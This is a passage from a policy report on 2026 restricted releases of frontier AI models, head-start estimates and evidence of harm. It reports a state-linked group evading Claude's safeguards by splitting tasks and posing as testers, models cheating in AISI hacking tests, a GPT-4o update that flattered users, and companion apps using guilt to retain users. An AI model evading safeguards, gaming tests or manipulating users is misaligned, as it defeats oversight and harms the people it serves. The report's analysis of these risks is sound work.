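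Several bills in Congress would go further. One, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security testing. California passed a frontier AI law in 2025, which is mainly about transparency and doesn't require developers to get the state's permission to release a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that the state was still working out how to implement the law in November 2026.

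The Commerce Department has also shown it is willing to stop access to a single company's model by letter, and neither the June order nor the accord removed that power. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only legislation would give developers lasting protection, because a later administration can undo executive measures as easily as this one made them.

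De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review models with advanced hacking ability before release, but wants it to publish the thresholds that trigger a review. For decades, the government has published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds covered by its export rules, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A comparable threshold for AI would be harder to write, since nobody can measure hacking ability as simply as key length. De Mooy suggests a public measure of computing power or capability as a first screen, backed by secret tests.

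Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, where he concedes that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos. He objects to a president doing so in secret, since the president could favour a company his family had invested in, or let one political party use a new model before an election and refuse the other. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

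### Comparing the cases

| Release | Who decided | Stated ground | Who had access | How long, and how it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | From early April; Anthropic also restricted its successors |
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | National security, without details | Nobody, once Anthropic had switched it off | 12 June to 1 July, after the department lifted its controls |
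| Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then also the Commerce Department | Hacking ability, then national security | Glasswing partners; nobody from 12 June; over 100 approved organisations from 26 June | Export controls ended on 30 June; Anthropic's own limits continued |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source | Partners approved by the government | 26 June to 9 July, when general release began |
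| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions | OpenAI | Critical level under its own rules | A small group of testers | From September, with plans to widen access |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | — | A restricted first group | From 30 September |

The government could stop a release much faster than it could set the terms for allowing one. The June order took effect in an evening, but the department took two weeks to approve the first organisations and 18 days to lift its controls. A rule aimed at foreigners also cut off every American user, because Anthropic had built its service without needing to know users' nationality. The limit on GPT-5.6 was less disruptive because it came before launch, when no business yet depended on the model.

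Reviewing models before release would avoid some of that disruption, but the government stopped Fable 5 even though government testers had worked on it for weeks before its launch. A standing process would therefore also need a rule for withdrawing a model after release, which the June executive order doesn't contain.

Restricted releases in 2026 had inconsistent criteria for who got access. Anthropic selected organisations by how many people depended on their software and how secure they were. The Commerce Department first used nationality, a crude test that would refuse a British hospital and admit an American criminal, and then switched to a list of approved organisations. For GPT-5.6, the government approved customers individually. OpenAI later gave ordinary subscribers Astra, a stronger model, but withheld its most dangerous functions.

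Some of this difference may reflect learning, and the treatment of GPT-5.6 is evidence that the government wasn't only pursuing Anthropic. But Anthropic received a legal order with penalties, while OpenAI received a request it could comply with before launch. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from the models, the timing of the Amazon report or the government's quarrel with Anthropic.

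The developers generally explained their decisions in more detail than the government did. Anthropic and OpenAI published long accounts of what their models could do and how they had tested the safeguards, though both had a commercial interest in seeming careful and in getting their products back on sale. The government's reasons became public mostly through leaked letters, unnamed officials and a post on X. Officials may have had classified evidence they couldn't publish, but the letter of 12 June didn't give even Anthropic the details. The company therefore had to work out what the government wanted it to fix while its customers waited.

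## How long restricted access keeps a capability from spreading

The limit on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, while Anthropic has kept versions of Mythos with fewer safeguards for vetted organisations since April. These dates don't settle how long vetted users have a capability to themselves, because attackers may get it elsewhere before the restriction ends. The head start, H, runs from the day vetted users receive a model until the earliest of three events:

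H = min(R, E, F)

R is the time until the developer or government lifts the restriction, E is the time until someone offers an equally capable model without vetting, and F is the time until the restricted model leaks or its safeguards fail. A public version that reliably refuses dangerous requests doesn't end the head start. After Anthropic released Fable 5, attackers still had to get past its safeguards to gain the hacking ability of Mythos.

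Defenders get the full benefit only if H is longer than D, the time they need. Some repairs are very slow. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had planned to replace this cryptography in their own systems over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and local governments will probably need longer. The companies are keeping their methods secret, but warn that others could make similar discoveries.

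A security fix can also show attackers the flaw it repairs. In a project listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. D therefore has to include the time users take to install a fix.

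### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers can estimate E from how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months. It compared models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It used a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew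 to six months.

Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The index also omits models without enough public scores, including some that companies have held back, so it measures the gap to the best models on sale, which may be less capable than the best models that exist.

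*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures from a different index. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured on release day is shorter than the average over time because it leaves out the wait for the next release.

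The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. If the draft export rules that China published in October kept the strongest Chinese weights from the rest of the world, the open-weight lag elsewhere would, on these figures, grow from about three months to about six.

A model can be close to the frontier in general but further behind at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. In AISI's unpublished tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

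AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. The main one had 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had only a few such networks. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan.

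The simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, so the results don't show which real organisations a model could break into. AISI also didn't try especially hard to get the best out of the open models, so they may be somewhat closer to the frontier than they appear. More importantly for restricted access, the closed models that the open ones matched all predate April 2026, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI says its result doesn't predict how soon open models will make similar jumps.

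Later evidence is mixed. A joint British and American test found Moonshot's Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking tasks, so its CyberGym score may exaggerate its wider ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models on Epoch's combined index of hacking tests.

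Another developer probably took around seven months to match Mythos Preview's general ability. Anthropic announced the model in early April, and by 4 November Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Fable 5.1, the successor to a public model in the same class as Mythos Preview. An open model with the same hacking skill may take longer. In June, Anthropic forecast that this would take another 6 to 12 months.

### Two months, six months or indefinitely

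Suppose an equally capable open model arrives either four or seven months after vetted users get access, the two ends of AISI's range, and that the restricted model neither leaks nor loses its safeguards. A software company might need three months to repair its products and distribute the fixes, while a hospital might need twelve to replace old equipment. (These two times are assumptions.)

| Length of restriction | Head start if E is 4 months | Head start if E is 7 months | Long enough for the software company? | Long enough for the hospital? |
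|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 2 months | 2 months | No | No |
| Six months | 4 months | 6 months | Yes | No |
| Indefinite | 4 months | 7 months | Yes | No |

Extending the restriction from two months to six adds two to four months of head start. Making it indefinite adds at most one more month, and denies the model to honest users long after attackers have an equivalent. Even an indefinite restriction on this model would not give the hospital enough time to replace its equipment, so it would need help to replace it faster, or other protection in the meantime.

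A leak after one month would cut every figure in the table to one month. If the chance of a leak were 5 per cent each month, the model would have about a 26 per cent chance of leaking within six months. A government that plans on the full six months is therefore relying on the developer to keep the model secure, as well as on rivals taking that long to match it.

A head start shorter than D still postpones attacks and protects organisations that finish early. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model and the company strengthened its controls. Two weeks is long enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but it wouldn't help an organisation that installs updates every three months.

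### Distillation and theft

The table treats E as fixed, but restricting a model may itself slow competitors. One way to catch up is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The competitor doesn't get the original weights and needs a capable model to start from, but it avoids much of the work of producing good examples.

A competitor can't distil a model it can't query, so E might be longer for a restricted model than for the models in AISI's comparison, most of which were sold to the public. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much longer, because a competitor can also catch up through its own research.

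Safeguards may have a similar effect. The Decoder suggests that distillation could help explain why Kimi K3 trails American models at hacking. This may be because a distilled model learns from its source's answers, and the source refuses many questions about attacks. But the public version still answers ordinary programming questions, and Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability largely to its general skill with software. Blocking only the dangerous answers would therefore slow the spread of hacking ability through distillation but not stop it.

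Theft spreads a capability faster, because the thief gets the finished model and can try to train its refusals away. Newsbomb's *OpenAI και Anthropic εντόπισαν αδυναμίες στην κρυπτογράφηση του Διαδικτύου μέσω της ΑΙ* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that rates OpenAI and Anthropic at about the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can resist common attacks but remains vulnerable to sophisticated espionage by states.

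A state that stole a model would probably keep the theft secret. Defenders would then lose their head start against that state, possibly without knowing it, but not against ordinary criminals, who would still have to wait for an open model. If someone published the stolen weights, defenders would lose their head start against everyone at once. A safeguard failure on a hosted model is easier to reverse. After the reported bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic could add a filter and put the model back online, but it couldn't have recalled stolen weights.

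### Restriction as a way to buy time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks governments should plan for dangerous capabilities to spread. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep such capabilities from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

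Toner points out that training the best model in the world becomes more expensive every year, while reaching any fixed level of ability becomes cheaper. A government can keep track of the few companies that can afford to train the best models. But helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, and in time, reaching that level may take only a computer that many people own. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

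Later measurements support her claim about costs. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, a government knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for instance by helping infrastructure companies improve their security, screening DNA orders or stockpiling protective equipment. In a related, earlier case, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes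 less feasible as more developers can build it, and that such control blocks good uses as well as bad ones.

Toner supports some restriction but rejects the aim of keeping a dangerous capability scarce forever. Delaying the release of open equivalents lengthens the buffer before it spreads, and so does forecasting the capability before anyone has built it. She suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

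The spread of older models would matter less if defenders always had a better model than attackers. Toner thinks this can work to some extent, but defenders still have to put the better model to use. A frontier model can find a flaw in a water company's control system today, but the company may need months to shut the system down safely and replace it. She also warns that AI could progress so fast, or someone could make existing models so much better at hacking, that the buffer would be too short.

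Her argument covers only human misuse, and she is less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a more hopeful view of that danger. It argues that if companies had learned to make their own models safe, a lead of about six months would let those models warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare. The essay adds that nobody yet knows how to make models safe in this way.

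The buffer may also be longer than public comparisons suggest. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after that. The measured lag would be four months, but the developer would have had the capability ten months before the open model did. If companies now keep their best models for longer, as the people who spoke to Mills said, the gap between internal and open models could widen while the public figures stay the same. The cryptographic discoveries are consistent with this but don't show how large the gap is.

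Keeping a model internal for longer would delay attackers, but it would give defenders a head start only if the developer let them use the model or shared what it found. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes serious flaws being disclosed so quickly in October that they strained the people who respond to attacks. Early access helps defenders less if they already have more flaws than they can fix.

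### The controls on encryption

In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict another kind of software, strong encryption, by classing it as a munition. Companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it. The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of its key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export some products with 40-bit keys. Netscape therefore made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

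People determined to have strong encryption got it despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters also printed PGP's code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. Programmers in other countries wrote strong encryption themselves from published mathematics. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

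US export controls did delay ordinary use of strong encryption abroad. Most people there relied on whatever came with their browser, and for about five years that was usually the weak 40-bit version. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. American companies had to maintain two versions of their products or sell the weak one to everyone, while foreign competitors could offer better security. The weak encryption was still causing security problems in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force many websites to use the old export-grade keys because the sites had never removed them.

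The US government loosened its controls on encryption exports in stages. In 1996 President Bill Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which allowed 56-bit keys if companies promised to develop systems that let officials recover the keys. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Software companies kept pressing for change, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the limits on publishing encryption code violated free speech, though the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review.

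Controls on strong encryption kept it from millions of ordinary users but failed to stop a determined minority. That is worrying for anyone designing restrictions on AI, because tiered access has to stop a malicious minority. Frontier models are harder to recreate, though. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a textbook, so the controls caused almost no delay for anyone with that skill, while training a frontier model takes enormous computing power that few organisations can afford.

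The advantage of restricted access lasts only until someone publishes the weights of an equivalent model, which people can copy as easily as they copied PGP. A government that kept its restriction after that point would be in the same position as the United States in the last years of its encryption controls, when foreign companies could sell encryption products that American companies could not.

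## Whether wide access causes more harm than it prevents

Delaying a capability makes sense only if wide access to it would do more harm than good. To judge this, researchers need to know a model's uplift, or how much it adds to what a person could already do with other tools. They have measured uplift in detail for persuasion, and in a large trial for laboratory biology. For computer attacks, they have much more evidence about what models can do in tests than about what criminals have achieved with them.

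### Finding flaws and fixing them

The partners in Project Glasswing found flaws quickly. In May, Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 serious flaws found by the partners had been fixed.

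The record is more complete for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, which had these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
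| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. That figure overstates how well users were protected, because the dashboard counts a fix once the maintainers publish it, whether or not users have installed it. But many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. It also said that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

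Anthropic has since sent thousands of reports that no outside firm had checked, partly because some maintainers asked for everything at once. Maintainers must now sort these reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor.

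A harsher assessment from the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, 15 more than in September. The dashboard's count of fixes rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period, and it is unclear why the two records differ so much. By either count, fixes fell far behind the 11,813 possible flaws that Anthropic's models added.

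VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. Perhaps most of the flaws are of little use to criminals, or defenders fixed them in time. Flaws usually enter the public catalogue when a fix is ready or nearly ready, so the count is weak evidence about the thousands that remain unfixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic publishes too little for anyone to check.

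Companies repaired their own code faster than open-source maintainers did. Anthropic reported in May that business customers of Claude Security, a tool that then used the publicly available model Opus 4.7, had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by November, though the flaws the companies fixed may have been less serious. This is some of the best evidence that broad access helps defenders, and the companies were using a weaker model than Mythos.

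Volunteer maintainers may gain more from finished fixes than from longer lists of bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits runs a programme covering 70 open-source codebases, and counts both the bugs it has found and the fixes it has proposed. Maintainers had accepted 466 fixes for 2,036 reported bugs, or 23 per cent.

### Why attackers and defenders gain unequally

An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw in one valuable system, while defenders have to confirm each flaw, write and test a fix, and get every user to install it. A model helps both sides find flaws faster, but it does much less to speed up installing fixes at a hospital that can update its equipment only when no patient is using it.

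If 10,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw, and half of those still exposed install the fix each month, 1,250 would still be exposed after three months. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that Moody's, the credit-rating company, had found that flaws already under attack typically take three months to patch.

The advantage could shift from attackers to defenders over time. A software company that runs a strong model on new code can remove flaws before anyone installs the software, which leaves fewer for attackers to find. Whether wide access does net harm therefore depends partly on when it comes. Releasing a model with the full hacking ability of Mythos while thousands of known flaws are unfixed would favour attackers, but the same release might favour defenders once they had fixed those flaws.

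Anthropic has been widening access. In August it put Mythos 5 into Claude Security and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Offering the model inside a tool for repairing code could let more companies benefit without giving them a general assistant for hacking.

### Attacks in tests and in practice

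Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the British AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a simulated industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-5.5 finished the company attack in 2 of 10 attempts but passed slightly more of the separate expert-level tasks, 71.4 per cent to Mythos Preview's 68.6, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

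Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. On the company network, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 26 to 88 per cent for Mythos Preview and about 3 to 56 per cent for GPT-5.5.

The tests also start after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network, and they don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI found models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, which could inflate their scores. But it also found that models did better when testers let them use more computing power, so a determined attacker could get more out of a model than a test with a tight computing limit suggests.

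In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group broke into a small number of them. The group got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

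The campaign is good evidence that skilled attackers can use a product on general sale to do more with fewer people. It is weaker evidence that AI let them break into organisations they could not have reached otherwise, because state hackers were breaking into such organisations long before they had AI, and nobody knows how many of these victims the group would have reached anyway. Outside researchers also complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details to check its account.

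Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days and banned the accounts. It could do this because it hosted the model. Checking users at registration might have helped less, since a state can set up a convincing front company.

HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has since confirmed that attackers used an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first known case of its kind. These incidents show that the danger is real, but two cases are too few to show how common such attacks are.

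### Novices in a biology laboratory

For biological weapons, the fear is that a model could teach an untrained person to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this with harmless materials. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One had ordinary internet access, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

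Over eight weeks, the participants spent 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

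That difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

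Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish. The clearest sign of help was in the task of growing cells, where 69 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

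The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a huge uplift from the models of mid-2025, at least for novices with four hours of training in using them, but poor evidence that there was no uplift. Even a modest uplift could matter if many people tried, because a single success might cause a pandemic. But the trial did not test obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or combining the steps into a complete project, and those might stop a novice however capable the model was.

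The result has also aged quickly. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that later models may make less often. Help Net Security, citing the research group METR, reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every four months since late 2024. Nobody can convert that growth into a measure of laboratory skill, so only a new trial could show how much current models help.

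### Persuading people

The best measurements of uplift concern persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI model. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare.

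The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information in its replies. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. A regulator could in theory impose the same limit on a product, but that would make it much less useful to anyone who wanted a quick or detailed answer.

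AI also did better than professional fundraisers at raising money. Participants talked to Claude or a fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even a small shift could matter in a close election if a campaign reached enough voters, but the participants were paid to engage, typically for 14 minutes, and voters may not reply at all.

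This evidence gives little support for restricting access to the newest models. The experiments used ordinary commercial models, some already more than a year old. If the next model were restricted to laboratories, campaigns would still have tools that persuade better than their staff. Labeling messages as AI-generated may not help much either, since earlier research hasn't found that it makes them less persuasive.

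Accuracy is a more promising target, because participants were poor at recognising false claims and found them about as persuasive as true ones. A developer can train and test a hosted model for accuracy, and can refuse to let it be used for covert political campaigns.

### Dependence, self-harm and minors

Harm to ordinary users is the harm most closely tied to mass-market release. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. A similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

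These figures show how many distressed people use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service of this size will have many such users. Talking to ChatGPT may make some of them feel better and others worse.

In a trial published in 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied the effects of chatbot use on 981 adults over four weeks. They assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used the chatbot most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone had one.

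The most serious allegations concern teenagers. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after forming an attachment to a character on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personalities. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Both families sued. Raine's parents say ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his distress from them. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle the Setzer case, so no court decided what caused his death.

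Such cases can't establish how often chatbots contribute to self-harm, but many minors use them. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly.

There is good evidence that product design causes part of the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model excessively flattering. The company had given more weight to users' immediate approval during training. The earlier version was about as capable, so the flattery came from a training choice and was not an unavoidable result of greater intelligence.

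Researchers at Harvard Business School found something similar in companion apps. In more than a third of 1,200 conversations in which users said goodbye, the app used guilt, curiosity or another emotional appeal to keep them talking. One of the six apps, made for wellbeing, didn't do this at all. In experiments, such appeals led people to send up to 14 times as many further messages.

Capability still contributes to these harms, because people form attachments more easily to something that speaks fluently and remembers what they have told it. But the models in these cases were much less capable than today's best, so a law that kept only the newest models in laboratories would leave every existing companion app on sale.

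Companies and governments have begun to change the products rather than withdraw them. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Since January 2026, California has required companion services to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to AI. Rules like these are less disruptive than withdrawing the technology, but teenagers can lie about their age, and stricter checks would mean collecting identity documents from adults too.

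### Which harms call for restriction

| Harm | Effect of keeping new frontier models in laboratories | Product rules that could help | What nobody has measured well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer attacks | Delays attacks that need the newest abilities, but also delays some repairs | Identity checks, monitoring, and repair tools with limited functions | How many attacks succeed because of AI, and how many users install the fixes it makes possible |
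| Biological weapons | Denies novices any extra help until open models catch up | Filters on hosted models and screening of DNA orders | Uplift from current models, with and without safeguards |
| Political persuasion | Little, since older models already persuade well | Accuracy tests and bans on covert campaigns | Effects on people who haven't agreed to take part |
| Dependence and self-harm | Very little | Age limits, crisis procedures, and bans on manipulative design | What happens to similar people who don't use chatbots |

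The case for restricting access is strongest for biology. The measured effect of AI on people's ability to cause biological harm is small and uncertain, but a single failure could start an epidemic. That risk is a reason to keep dangerous biological abilities away from the public, which developers can do without withholding a whole model if its safeguards work.

In October, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective and selective safeguard. However, users could undo it by training the models further.

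For computer attacks, the missing evidence should be easier to collect. If Anthropic published how long each Glasswing partner took to fix its serious flaws, researchers could compare repair times at the first partners and at those that joined in June, for the weeks when only the first partners had the model. They would need to allow for differences between the groups, because Anthropic didn't choose them at random. With records of attacks on these organisations, they could also check whether faster repairs had made them safer.

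## How much of the benefit depends on a mass market

Keeping the newest models in laboratories would also deprive the public of the benefits of using them. This loss is easy to overstate, because most measurements of AI's value compare having a chatbot or programming tool with having none. If a ban covered only stronger models, people would lose the difference between what they could do with the strongest model and what they can do with the best one still on sale. Few researchers have tried to measure that difference.

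### What people do with chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzes about a million messages that adults sent to ChatGPT on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed identifying details and sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher read them. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

In June 2025, 73 per cent of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Work messages still more than tripled over that year, to 716 million a day. Nearly 80 per cent of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. About one message in ten asked for tutoring or teaching, while only 4.2 per cent concerned programming. People who wanted writing help mostly supplied their own text and asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate it.

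The models that did all this are now old, so a ban on selling new models would not end these uses. But new capabilities create new uses. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that after the company released a new image generator in April 2026, the share of messages involving images or other media grew to 7.8 per cent. In Brazil and Colombia, the share was more than 10 per cent.

These figures leave out much of the demanding work. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), they exclude business accounts and Codex, the company's programming tool, and so probably understate business and technical use. Claude has a different mix of users. In February 2026, tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs made up 35 per cent of conversations on its consumer service, according to Anthropic (2026). But personal use had grown from 35 to 42 per cent of conversations in three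 months, partly because more casual users had signed up.

### What users would accept to give AI up

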